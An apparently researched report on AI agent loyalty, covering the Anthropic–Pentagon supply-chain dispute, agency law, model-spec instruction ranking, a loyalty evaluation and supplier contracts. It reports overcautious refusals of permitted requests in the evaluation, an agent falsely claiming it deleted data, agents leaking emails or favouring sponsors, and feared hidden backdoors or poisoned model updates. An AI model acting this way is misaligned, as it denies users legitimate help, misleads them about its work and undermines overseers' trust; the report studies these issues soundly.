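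Anthropic gave a different reason for each limit. It said Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, it argued that AI enables things existing law was not written to address, so a use could be lawful and still dangerous. Better models could remove the first objection but would not settle the second, which is a disagreement about policy.

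The government complained that Anthropic wanted a veto over the Pentagon's decisions. The most concrete evidence is Michael's statement that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. He later described this as an "approval role" in operational decisions. Lin read the reported arrangement as an offer to relax the policy and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other control over operations. Both descriptions can be true, because Anthropic could offer exceptions and still require the Pentagon to ask for them.

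On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal determination followed on 3 March.

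### From a kill switch to a poisoned update

The government's technical argument changed during the case. In a memo of 2 March, Michael wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He also warned of "hidden biases or backdoors" in a model that the Pentagon could not inspect. After Anthropic submitted evidence that it had no access to deployed models, the government stopped relying on the first claim and argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version, for instance by secretly training it to reflect the company's moral and policy judgements.

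This second argument is technically plausible because tests can miss a hidden behaviour, as the experiments with training data showed. The Pentagon's checks before deployment might therefore fail to detect a limit that Anthropic had concealed. Lin noted that the government's record contained no discussion of these checks or explanation of why they would be inadequate.

But every maker of a large model has the same power. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its case there depended on whether it could trust Anthropic. Lin found nothing to suggest that Anthropic, which had stated its limits openly and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, would resort to sabotage.

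One reasonable reply is that a buyer who can't verify what a model has learned has to rely on what it knows of the maker's intentions, and Anthropic had said it did not want Claude to perform some lawful military tasks. At the appeal hearing in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's lack of trust in the vendor were reason enough to see a risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

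The government told the California court that its concern about secret changes existed regardless of its contractual rights. If so, Anthropic could not have removed the risk by signing the Pentagon's terms. The contract could settle which uses Anthropic permitted, but Anthropic would still have been able to train the next model not to carry them out.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. Both laws cover the risk of sabotage and of someone maliciously adding an unwanted function, but the wording around those acts differs.

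| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest act covered | To "otherwise subvert" a system | To "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Does an open contract limit qualify? | No | Restrictions trained into the model can |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
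| Result | For Anthropic on most claims | For the government, 2–1 |

Lin concluded that the first law targets covert acts and hacks, not a supplier's public position on contract terms. She also found that Hegseth had not properly considered less drastic measures, and that the Pentagon had not obtained a risk assessment from the official its own rules required. The assessment came instead from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. The government conceded that no law authorised Hegseth's order banning military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

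The D.C. Circuit's majority read the second law more broadly, holding that training restrictions into Claude counted as manipulating its design and operation, whatever the motive. *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions" and "no quarrel" with the California ruling's conclusions about the other law. The two rulings therefore do not directly contradict each other on what the laws mean.

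The majority relied partly on limits that Anthropic had already trained into Claude, and partly on changes it might make later. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it from doing work the Pentagon considered authorised. The two disputed limits were contractual, so this was a prediction that Anthropic might also train them into the model. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority also accepted that the Pentagon could break with Anthropic completely instead of reviewing each use of Claude separately.

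Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage", and covers only subversive and deceptive acts. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes her warning that the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk for enforcing restrictions that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. CCIA is a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court. The National Law Review adds that a software company that can cut off a customer for non-payment or send out updates might also fit the majority's definition.

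The majority's reading could also discourage suppliers from publishing their limits, because doing so would give the government evidence that they manipulate their products. A supplier that kept similar limits quiet might never attract attention. Buyers would then know less about the models they depend on.

### The same dates, two different motives

The courts contradicted each other about why the Pentagon acted, though both reasoned from the timing of events. Under the First Amendment, the government may decline to buy from a company but may not punish it for its opinions.

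The D.C. Circuit's majority concluded that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk because Amodei refused a contract term, according to a passage reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). The majority noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding without suffering for it, and that the Pentagon included the company in a $200 million contract in July 2025. Negotiations continued after Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons. The Pentagon made the designation only when he refused the term.

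Lin began with the limits rather than the advocacy. The limits had always applied to the Pentagon's use of Claude, and while they were in force the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Nobody at the Pentagon recorded a supply chain concern until the dispute had become public. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael also emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that the company was an unacceptable threat.

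The timing does not show whether Anthropic was punished for its refusal or for its public criticism, because Amodei's statement of 26 February was both, and the punishment came a day later. Michael's memo does not separate the two causes either. He wrote that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and rose again when the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Two courts reached opposite conclusions about motive even though they had emails and sworn statements from the people involved, which is far more evidence than an auditor has from a model's answers alone.

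### A safeguard for some people, a divided loyalty for others

Suppose a future version of Claude refused to combine Americans' phone, travel and purchase records for a military analyst, even though government lawyers had approved the task. The analyst would be relying on a tool that followed its maker's principles over the needs of the organisation using it. The refusal might protect the privacy of the people in the records, who have no contract with anyone in the supply chain.

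Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) defends the Pentagon's position. AFPI filed the only outside brief supporting the government at the D.C. Circuit. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but says it should not become embedded in military systems while keeping a "private veto over lawful operations". In his view, decisions about war belong to officials accountable to the public. His point about embedding is strong, because an organisation that has built its work around a model cannot replace it in the middle of an operation.

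The case for Anthropic is that accountability to the public can fail, and that a supplier may know its product's weaknesses better than the buyer. A model that followed every lawful instruction would offer no protection against harms the law does not yet prohibit. Claude's reluctance to promote lenders in the payday loan experiment is a small example of such protection, and it came from the same kind of influence over a model's behaviour that the D.C. Circuit treated as a risk.

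Neither argument shows that a model maker's judgement is generally better or worse than a customer's. A maker can also change its mind, or train in a limit that protects its own business and call it a safety measure. It therefore matters whether the customer knew about the limit before relying on the product. The Pentagon knew about both contractual limits and could have bought from someone else. It could not know as precisely how Claude's trained values would affect an unfamiliar task, even after testing.

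Choosing another supplier would not have removed Claude entirely, because contractors also used it. The government argued in California that its ordinary purchasing powers did not deal adequately with Anthropic as a subcontractor. Lin answered that Michael's memo had not mentioned this concern and that ordinary procurement rules already restrict some subcontractors. Still, any buyer at the end of a long supply chain faces this problem, because ending its own contract with a supplier does not remove that supplier's model from other vendors' products.

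### Costs so far and the pending appeal

The record contains no case of Anthropic sabotaging a model or interfering with one in use. The documented harm to the government consists of refused requests, such as the CDC's, and uncertainty about future ones.

The harm to Anthropic is better documented, although the largest figures are forecasts. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with worries about the designation. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the US Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic predicted that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. The D.C. Circuit was sceptical about the damage to Anthropic's reputation and noted that the company's valuation had reportedly risen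 above $900 billion since the exclusion.

The dispute also burdened other companies in the supply chain. In March the Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work. Lin suspended these measures from 26 March, but her order did not cover the designation under the second law, and the D.C. Circuit declined to pause that designation in April. According to the National Law Review, it is unclear whether the ban covers an accounting or human resources tool that runs on Claude and only indirectly supports a contract. Contractors may not know which model such a tool uses, and some may remove every Anthropic product to be safe.

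Huamani notes that the September ruling does not bar Anthropic from the federal government as a whole. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, either through the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could cover every government contractor, according to the summary in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

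Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that the court would probably rehear the case. It had not announced a decision by then. He based his prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch. The exclusion remains in effect until the court acts.

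### Why incidents cannot be turned into a rate

This dispute became public because Anthropic refused openly, the government retaliated or responded openly, and the company could afford to sue. A supplier that accepted the Pentagon's terms, or quietly trained its own preferences into a model, would have left no such record. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised the same concerns, which is evidence of what those vendors said in negotiations but not of how their models behave.

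Collecting more incidents would not solve the problem. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui et al., 2026) reviewed 98 sources on malicious attacks against AI agents, including research papers, security advisories and incident reports, and identified 284 distinct attacks. Attacks through tools and MCP servers made up the largest share. But the review counts methods, so a technique demonstrated once in a laboratory counts as much as one that affected thousands of users. It also covers only malicious attacks, which would exclude the CDC's refused prompts and a disagreement over contract terms.

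Restrictions on suppliers are no better a measure, because they also reflect which companies a government distrusts. By December 2026 the US government had restricted the Chinese AI company DeepSeek as well. *DeepSeek Order Raises Stakes For AI Supply Chain Diligence* (Howard and Lerman, 2026) describes supply chain powers as an increasingly important tool. More designations could mean that suppliers have become riskier or only that officials use these powers more often.

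The census of advertising in tool servers could report a percentage because the researchers knew how many servers they had examined. A comparable figure for model makers would require a list of deployed models, including those that never caused a dispute, and a way to find the restrictions or preferences trained into each one.

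## Agency law and the duty of loyalty

Under US law, a human travel agent who secretly takes money from a hotel breaches the duty of loyalty to the traveller, even if the hotel is a good choice. The duty requires an agent to act for the principal and not for itself or a conflicting party. It comes from agency law, which state courts have mostly developed. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) sets out the rules, and courts and legislatures widely rely on it. Software cannot owe such a duty, and scholars disagree about which of the companies behind an AI agent should owe it, if any.

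### What a human agent owes the principal

An agency relationship begins when one person agrees that another will act on her behalf and under her control, and the other consents. The agent then owes her several duties.

| Duty | What the agent must do | How a travel agent could breach it |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Act for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the work | Choosing a worse hotel to please a business partner |
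| No outside benefit | Take nothing of value from a third party in connection with the work | Keeping a hotel's commission |
| No adverse dealing | Not act as, or for, the other side of the deal | Booking a room in a hotel the agent secretly owns |
| Confidentiality | Not use the principal's confidential information for anyone else | Telling the hotel the most the traveller would pay |
| Disclosure | Pass on facts the principal would want to know | Keeping quiet about a cheaper room |
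| Obedience | Stay within the authority given and follow lawful instructions | Spending more than the traveller allowed |

The rule on outside benefits applies to the payment itself, so the traveller does not have to show that a commission changed the recommendation. This could help greatly with AI systems, because the traveller could use payment records to prove that a company took a hotel's money even if nobody could explain the model's choice.

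A principal can consent to a conflict of interest, but the agent must act in good faith, disclose every fact that would reasonably affect the principal's judgement, and otherwise deal fairly. The consent must cover a specific transaction, or a type of transaction that the principal could expect in the ordinary course of the work. An agent who acts for both sides of a deal must tell each about the other. Disclosing in a travel app's terms that partners may pay the company would probably not be enough, because the traveller still wouldn't know which hotels pay or how much.

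In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues explain that a disloyal agent may have to give up its profits and pay for the harm. In the earlier example, the traveller loses 10 if the tool's supplier steers her to hotel B, which pays it a commission of 12. Suppose the supplier were the traveller's agent and earned nothing else from her choice. Having to give up the commission alone would not deter it, since a supplier that escaped detection half the time would still keep 6 on average. If it also had to pay for her loss, being caught would take away the 12 and add a bill of 10, so favouring B would no longer be profitable once the chance of detection reached about 55%.

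### Subagents and tool suppliers

An agent may appoint a subagent to do part of the work if the principal has authorised it. The subagent is then an agent of both the principal and the appointing agent, and the appointing agent is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. Suppose a travel agency asks a firm in Lisbon to choose a traveller's hotel, and the firm takes a secret commission. The traveller can hold the agency responsible, and she may also have a claim against the Lisbon firm, although she never signed a contract with it.

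Such a claim would be valuable in an AI supply chain, where the traveller may have a contract with only one of six companies. But a subagent has to agree to act for the principal, and a company that merely sells search results to a deployer has probably not agreed to that.

Many booking tools openly work for the seller. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier draft of the paper by Cheong and colleagues, gives the example of a customer who asks Alaska Airlines' AI agent to book a cheap flight. The customer is at best a third party dealing with the airline, not the agent's principal. By the same reasoning, a hotel group's app inside ChatGPT owes the traveller no duty of loyalty. The duty matters more for an assistant or booking tool that claims to choose on the traveller's behalf.

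### An agent with many controllers

The law treats software as a tool. In a textbook on agency law, Kleinberger (2011) writes that a computer program cannot be an agent even when it acts as an intermediary. Cheong and colleagues argue that the problem is more basic than legal status, because an AI agent does not have the kind of relationship with its user that agency law assumes.

Applying agency law means identifying one principal and one agent at each link in a chain. An AI agent's behaviour depends on the company that trained the model, the company that runs it, the developer who writes its instructions, the suppliers of its tools and data, and the user. An agency relationship requires control, but control over an AI agent is spread across the model, the system prompt, the tools and the safety filters, none of which the user can inspect or change. The user also has no contract with most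 of the companies involved. Cheong and colleagues conclude that no single company fits the role of agent.

They also argue that AI agents cannot perform an agent's duties. On loyalty, they cite the experiments in which models favoured sponsored flights, and an AI agent that disclosed 124 emails to someone other than its owner after that person called the request urgent. On disclosure, they describe an agent that said it had deleted certain names, when it had removed them from a file but not from the text of the session. An AI agent also struggles to tell its principal what a job will cost, since token use on the same coding task can vary by up to 30 times between runs. Courts also lack a professional standard of care for AI agents like those they apply to brokers and surgeons.

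The threat of liability deters people because they have money, reputations and freedom to lose, and software has none of these. Holding its maker responsible as an employer raises another problem. Employers are liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their work, and courts decide that scope partly by asking whether the employee had personal motives, a question that makes little sense for a model.

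*Agents Aren't Agents* argues that treating the software as a subagent does not work either. The draft's example is LitAI, a literary agency whose AI agents pitch new authors' books to publishers. A human subagent would be personally liable to the author and have to put the author's interests above LitAI's. But the software has no assets to pay damages, and LitAI's instructions override the author's. The draft concludes that LitAI itself must be the agent and take full responsibility for what its software does.

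This conclusion weakens the point about deterrence, because LitAI has money and a reputation, and it writes the instructions. The argument about many controllers is also less persuasive when one company has promised to act for the user, as LitAI has. It applies better to a model maker or data supplier that has made no such promise.

It is hard to prove which company caused the harm. If a travel assistant's model favours one hotel because of its training data, the traveller may never find out who was responsible. A secret commission is easier to deal with because the duty of loyalty forbids an agent from taking the payment, whatever effect it had on the model.

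Cheong and colleagues suggest laws that divide duties among the companies in the chain and ease the burden of proof when a defendant holds the evidence. They also want logs that record when a provider's rules or incentives override the user's goals, and clear notices that an AI agent is not a fiduciary, someone legally required to put another person's interests first. In the hotel example, such a log could reveal a deployer's instruction to favour B. It would miss a commission built into the supplier's ranking formula unless the supplier also had to keep records. A notice would correct the traveller's expectations but would not remove the commission.

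### Duties for model makers and deployers

Other scholars find agency law more useful as a guide. Cheong and colleagues list Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) among the works that use it to think about AI, and their earlier draft cites Kolt for the point that AI agents are not legal actors. So the dispute is more about how far the duties in agency law can guide new rules than about the legal status of software.

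In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai describe a user who wants an item for less than $500. The AI agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys the $450 one because its company has a deal with the seller. The user got what she asked for within her budget, so the agent was helpful in the usual sense and did no visible harm. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. Riedl and Desai therefore want developers to train models to be loyal to the principal, except where this would break the law. They also expect courts to treat companies more favorably if they adopt such practices before the law requires them.

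Training could make a model resist a deployer's instruction to favour hotel B. It would help much less with a commission that the tool's supplier keeps secret, because even a loyal model can choose only from the hotels the tool returns. Such training would also make the model less appealing to some deployers, who are its maker's paying customers.

A policy brief that Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, published in August 2026 would put the duty on companies. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, argue that both the company that trained the model and the company that offers the agent to users should be fiduciaries. They do not expect courts to impose this under existing law, because an agency relationship requires the principal to have direct control over the agent's actions. They want Congress to create the duty by statute, with at least four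 obligations:

- disclose referral fees, affiliate deals and other commercial relationships that could influence the agent
- not steer users towards the company's own products or partners in ways that materially undermine their interests
- use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else
- get the user's explicit consent before certain high-stakes actions

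The duty would apply only while an agent acts with authority that the user has delegated, and only within that task. Similarly, a 1974 US pensions law makes companies fiduciaries only to the extent that they perform certain functions. Genasci Smith and colleagues would begin with sectors such as healthcare and finance, where professionals already owe duties to patients and clients.

The result for the hotel commission depends on who receives the money. The tool's supplier might pass 4 of the 12 it receives for each booking to the deployer, or it might keep all 12.

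| Approach | Supplier shares the commission with the deployer | Supplier keeps the commission |
|---|---|---|
| Existing law, if the deployer is the traveller's agent | Deployer is in breach unless the traveller gave informed consent | Deployer took nothing, but may have to disclose the commission if it had reason to know of it |
| Existing law, if the supplier is also a subagent | Both are in breach without informed consent | Supplier is in breach, and the deployer is responsible for it |
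| Loyalty as a trained value | Model may resist an instruction to favour B | Model probably can't detect the commission |
| Statutory duty on model makers and deployers | Deployer must disclose the payment and not steer the traveller to a worse hotel | No clear duty on the supplier |

The HAI proposal is strong in the first case but weak in the second, because a company that only supplies a tool neither trains the model nor offers the agent to users. A deployer could extend the duty along the supply chain by contract, for instance with a flow-down clause that obliges a supplier to impose the same duty on its own subcontractors. A law limited at first to healthcare and finance would also leave out hotel bookings, even though the brief uses a travel agent that books a costly affiliated hotel as an example of disloyalty.

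Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that private lawsuits would not be enough to enforce the duty of loyalty, because users cannot see this kind of steering and usually lose too little from it to make suing worthwhile. They want companies to report incidents, such as an agent booking a costly partner hotel, to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency.

Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act of June 2026 would require providers of AI agents to register with the FTC and would forbid behaviour that benefits the provider but harms the user. It was still a discussion draft when the brief appeared.

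### Loyalty to the user and the safety of others

An AI agent that was completely loyal to its user might help that user harm other people. Cheong and colleagues call such an agent an "AI henchman". They warn that forcing AI agents to serve one user with undivided loyalty could be dangerous, because the agent would have to ignore its provider's safety limits, including those that protect other people.

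The Restatement of Agency limits an agent's duty of obedience to lawful instructions, and a human agent who commits a crime for the principal is personally liable. Riedl and Desai make the same exception for illegal acts. But this exception does not protect people from harm that the law permits, such as the dangerous surveillance that worried Anthropic.

Limiting the duty to conflicts of interest deals with more of the problem. A deployer that takes hotel B's money profits at the user's expense, but a model maker that refuses to help build a weapon does not, so a law could forbid the payment and still allow the refusal. The second obligation in the HAI brief comes close to this, since it covers steering users towards a company's own products and partners and does not mention refusals.

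The narrower duty has a drawback, which another of Riedl and Desai's examples illustrates. An AI agent buys a phonograph from the more expensive of two sellers because that seller has promised to help end animal cruelty, a value the agent learned in training. Nobody paid to influence the choice, so a rule against conflicts of interest would allow it. Riedl and Desai regard it as a breach of the loyalty a human agent would owe, because the developer's values cost the user money. Users could reasonably want protection from this too, but the law would then have to distinguish a developer's views on shopping from its views on safety.

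Companies could also misuse a safety exception. A booking assistant might refuse to use a rival's website "for security reasons" when the company's real purpose was to keep the commission. A regulator would then have to ask whether the company gained from the refusal and whether it applied the same standard to its own partners.

The HAI brief proposes limiting the duty to delegated tasks in high-stakes sectors, which would reduce the number of such disputes. It argues that professionals can manage competing obligations, citing healthcare and finance as examples. But those professionals have licensing rules and court decisions to guide them, and Cheong and colleagues found no equivalent for AI agents.

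### How published model rules rank instructions

Some model makers publish rules for what a model should do when instructions conflict. In OpenAI's Model Spec, every rule and instruction has a level of authority, and the model should follow the one with more authority. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that a small set of hard rules, mostly prohibitions, binds both users and developers. Other rules are defaults with less authority, which people can change. For instance, a user can override the default policy against abuse by asking the model to make fun of him.

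*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier edition, lists the levels of authority in order as platform, developer, user and guideline. The platform is OpenAI, and "developer" means the deployer. The model ignores untrusted data by default, so instructions hidden in a web page or a tool's result should carry no authority. Within one level, explicit instructions take priority over implied ones, and later instructions over earlier ones. In the October edition, OpenAI (2025) tells the model to obey users and developers except in specific categories where it must refuse or give a safer answer.

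A human agent would put the principal's lawful instructions first, but this ranking places the user below both the model's maker and the deployer. Riedl and Desai discuss an example from the February 2025 edition in which a seller's assistant declines to talk about a competitor's product and offers to describe the seller's similar product instead. This is reasonable if the customer knows the assistant works for the seller. They object to the same ranking in an assistant that claims to shop for the user, because a hidden instruction to favour certain sellers could then override the user's interests.

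The ranking gives better protection against tool suppliers, but only against their commands. The model should ignore an instruction in a tool's result to recommend hotel B. But if the tool listed B first and left out A, the model would have no instruction to ignore and would treat the list as information about hotels.

In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Under the Spec, models should serve what people value, within firm boundaries set by OpenAI, and treat instructions as usually the clearest sign of what people value. Faithfulness to human intent does not by itself settle a conflict between a deployer who wants to sell hotel B and a traveller who wants the better room. Published rules also state only how a model should behave, and in the experiments with sponsors' instructions, models given the same prompt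 behaved very differently.

### Loyalty by contract and the Loyal Agent Evals

A deployer can promise loyalty without a new law. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) proposes that companies write specific duties into their contracts with users and then test whether their AI agents observe them. One such duty would be to disclose any payment from a seller that influences a recommendation. The Stanford Loyal Agents Initiative commissioned the work. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents* page describes the initiative as a collaboration with Consumer Reports, the US consumer organisation.

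On 19 April 2026 Greenwood reviewed the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, and found that none committed the provider to a duty of loyalty. The terms generally left users to bear the risk of relying on an answer. OpenAI's agreement for business customers stated that neither party was the other's agent, but its consumer terms lacked that sentence.

Software companies that sell to law firms often accept a limited role as the firm's agent, with strict rules on confidentiality. They do so because, since *United States v. Kovel* (1961), the confidentiality of a client's communications with a lawyer can extend to an outsider who works as the lawyer's agent, such as the accountant in that case. This suggests that companies will take on such duties when customers need them to, though an individual customer, such as a traveller, has far less bargaining power than a law firm.

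The evaluation has 47 scenarios, 40 about consumers and seven about businesses. Each contains a request and a description of what a loyal agent should do. In April 2026 Greenwood ran them on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model that was old by then. The model's instructions included the duties from a sample contract and the user's limits, such as a $200 maximum per purchase and a list of approved sellers.

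Seven fixed checks tested for particular behaviours, such as asking for confirmation before a purchase. The confirmation check reflects a US law on electronic transactions, which may let a buyer cancel a mistaken purchase if the system gave no chance to correct the error. A larger model, GPT-4o, then compared the whole answer with the expected behaviour and scored it between 0 and 1.

| Test | Consumer scenarios | Business scenarios |
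|---|---|---|
| Overall judgement by GPT-4o | 33 of 40 passed | 7 of 7 passed |
| Offered a chance to confirm | 40 of 40 | 7 of 7 |
| Handled a conflict of interest properly | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 |

In all seven failures, the model refused a request that it should have accepted. It said it was not authorised to give valuations when asked what a 2018 Honda Civic was worth. It also refused to recommend a restaurant, apparently because it applied the limits on purchases to everything. One failure is debatable, because the model declined to produce a credit report on a named person for a bank, which many people would consider prudent. The pattern still matters to a deployer because a prompt full of duties can make an agent too cautious to be of much use to the person it is meant to serve.

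The results provide very little evidence about divided loyalty. Only three scenarios tested a conflict of interest, and a model that handled such conflicts properly half the time would pass all three one time in eight. In one of them, the model was supposed to explicitly disclose any affiliate relationship when recommending televisions. It didn't, but the check passed it anyway.

Another scenario was meant to test how the model handles a 5% referral commission on project-management software. The model refused to help because it treated the request as a subscription that the user had ruled out, so its handling of the commission was not tested. In the December 2025 run, the conflict check had passed this scenario because it detected no payment. Greenwood then changed the check to report such cases as not applicable.

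The perfect score for confirmation is also less impressive than it looks, because it includes requests with no purchase, such as the one about restaurants. Greenwood acknowledges that the scenarios do not represent ordinary use and that nobody has measured how much the judge's scores vary between runs.

The model in this test had instructions to be loyal, whereas the models in the flight experiments had instructions that favoured a sponsor. The test also examined only the text of single answers, and the model had no working tools. A model could pass every scenario and still recommend hotel B because a tool listed it first and omitted the commission. A deployer that promised loyalty would need a contract requiring the tool's supplier to disclose such payments.

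## Supply contracts and statutory duties along the chain

A deployer can promise its customers loyalty only as far as its suppliers will back the promise, and model makers usually sell on standard terms that smaller buyers cannot change. Suppose a travel agency buys a hotel-booking assistant from a small software vendor, the deployer, which pays a model maker for access to the model. The agency can negotiate its contract with the vendor, but the vendor has to accept the model maker's standard terms.

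*Agentic AI Supply Risk*, a legal analysis published on Mondaq in October 2026, describes a dispute between vendors and customers over who should answer for the maker of an AI model. Vendors say they don't know when a maker will retune, restrict or retire a model, and can't see its training data or explain its answers. If they promised customers more than the maker promises them, they would have to cover the difference themselves. Customers reply that the vendor chose the model and charges for the combined service, so it should be responsible for the maker as it would be for any subcontractor.

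Companies had a similar argument about cloud computing. Some providers wanted to treat a failure at a big cloud company like a power cut, for which nobody would blame them. Customers refused, and providers eventually dealt with the risk through backup systems, insurance and higher prices. According to the Mondaq analysis, models differ in an important way, because an outage stops the service while a retuned model keeps working and may decide differently. A model that starts to favour a sponsor has changed in this way, since every booking still goes through.

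Vendors of AI agents still accept little responsibility for how their products perform, according to Faegre Drinker's *Moving from generative AI to AI agents*. That position was easier to defend when customers checked everything a chatbot wrote, but the main attraction of an agent is that it works unsupervised. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI and the liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026) adds that many contracts make the customer responsible for legal compliance even though the supplier largely controls how the agent behaves.

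### What the makers' terms promise

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* offer its models "as is", with no warranty that their answers are accurate or complete. Anthropic can suspend a customer's access if one of its own vendors cuts it off, or if serving the customer would become materially more expensive, and it accepts no liability for the consequences. The terms generally limit each side's liability to the fees of the previous 12 months and exclude lost profits. They do not mention payments from advertisers or sellers.

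Anthropic gives an indemnity, a promise to cover the cost of outsiders' claims, but only for intellectual property claims. It excludes claims that arise from combining the service with other companies' technology, which is an agent vendor's main business.

OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025, since replaced, promised a little more. It warranted that the services would broadly match their documentation. If an update materially reduced what a service could do, OpenAI would notify the customer, who had five business days to decide whether to leave. But a model that began to favour certain hotels would still do everything described in its documentation, so it might not breach the warranty or require OpenAI to notify the customer.

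OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make customers responsible for what its agentic features do and buy. Customers use third-party apps at their own risk, and OpenAI may review or remove an app but has no duty to do so. OpenAI can therefore enforce its ban on ads in listed tools, but these terms give customers no right to demand enforcement.

Model makers' promises about data are much firmer. Anthropic promises not to train models on business customers' content, and OpenAI promised the same in its 2025 agreement unless the customer explicitly agreed otherwise. Model makers can evidently accept standard terms that limit their own commercial interests, so a standard promise not to sell placement inside answers also looks feasible.

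### Eight clauses

A customer with some bargaining power could ask its vendor for the following clauses.

| Clause | Disloyal act it addresses | How a breach might come to light | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of subcontractors | Moving work to a cheaper or conflicted supplier | Invoices or network records | Customer against vendor |
| Notice and testing of model changes | Serving a weaker or biased model | The same requests before and after | Customer against vendor; vendor against maker only if the maker promised notice |
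| Limits on data use | Selling travellers' messages or training on them | A leak, an insider or an inspection | Customer; data protection authorities |
| Disclosure of commissions and ownership | Recommending whoever pays, or a sister company | Payment and company records | Customer; regulators where the law requires disclosure |
| Audit and logs | Concealing any of the above | Missing records, or records that disagree | Customer or its auditor |
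| Flow-down | Leaving the disloyal act to a subcontractor | Reading the subcontract | Customer against vendor; vendor against subcontractor |
| Indemnity | Leaving the customer to pay for the harm | The vendor refuses a claim | Customer against vendor |
| Suspension and exit | Exploiting a customer that cannot leave | A trial switch fails | Customer, often without going to court |

Outsourcing contracts have long required suppliers to list their subcontractors, give advance notice of changes, and let the customer refuse them. For an AI agent, the list should include relays and tool servers as well as the model maker. RUSI's *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem* compares such a list to a software bill of materials, an inventory of every component in a program, but warns that AI services change continuously and often outside the deployer's control. When an agent can find new tools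 while it works, the list is reliable only if the contract also restricts the agent to approved tools.

The clause on model changes should define "model" to include versions and updates, as National Law Review's *Contract Architecture* (2026) recommends. Under the Mondaq proposal, the vendor would promptly notify the customer of a change, explain its likely effect, and test possible substitutes. The customer could reduce the agent's authority until it approved the change, for instance by letting the agent suggest hotels but not book them. Mayer Brown's *The Risks And Disputes That May Arise In Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that if the contract doesn't cover model changes, a customer could argue that downgrading the model breaches the general duty of good faith.

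Limits on data use should cover records of how people use the service as well as what they type. According to the National Law Review article, vendors often claim the right to use such records freely. A record of which rooms travellers rejected, and at what price, could be worth more to a hotel chain than the conversations.

A disclosure clause should cover any payment that depends on what the agent recommends, whether the vendor, an affiliate or a supplier receives it. It should also cover the amount of each payment and any hotels that these companies own.

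Mayer Brown's *Key Contract Issues For Agentic Managed Services* (2026) lists the records a vendor might have to keep, including tool use, model versions and, where appropriate, system instructions. These records could reveal an instruction to favour a sponsor, but not a relay that reports a false model name or a payment between two other companies. An ordinary audit may not reveal these either. The yearly reports in OpenAI's 2025 agreement, for example, dealt with security and would show little about who pays whom. Another Mayer Brown article, *Contracting Opportunities And Challenges For Emerging Agentic AI Companies* (2026), suggests audit rights over billing, which would address inflated token counts more directly.

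Flow-down clauses work best when the buyer is the stronger party. OpenAI's *Professional services security measures* (2026) require its subcontractors to protect every system and process that handles confidential data and to apply the rules to all staff involved. A small vendor has no comparable way to impose duties on OpenAI.

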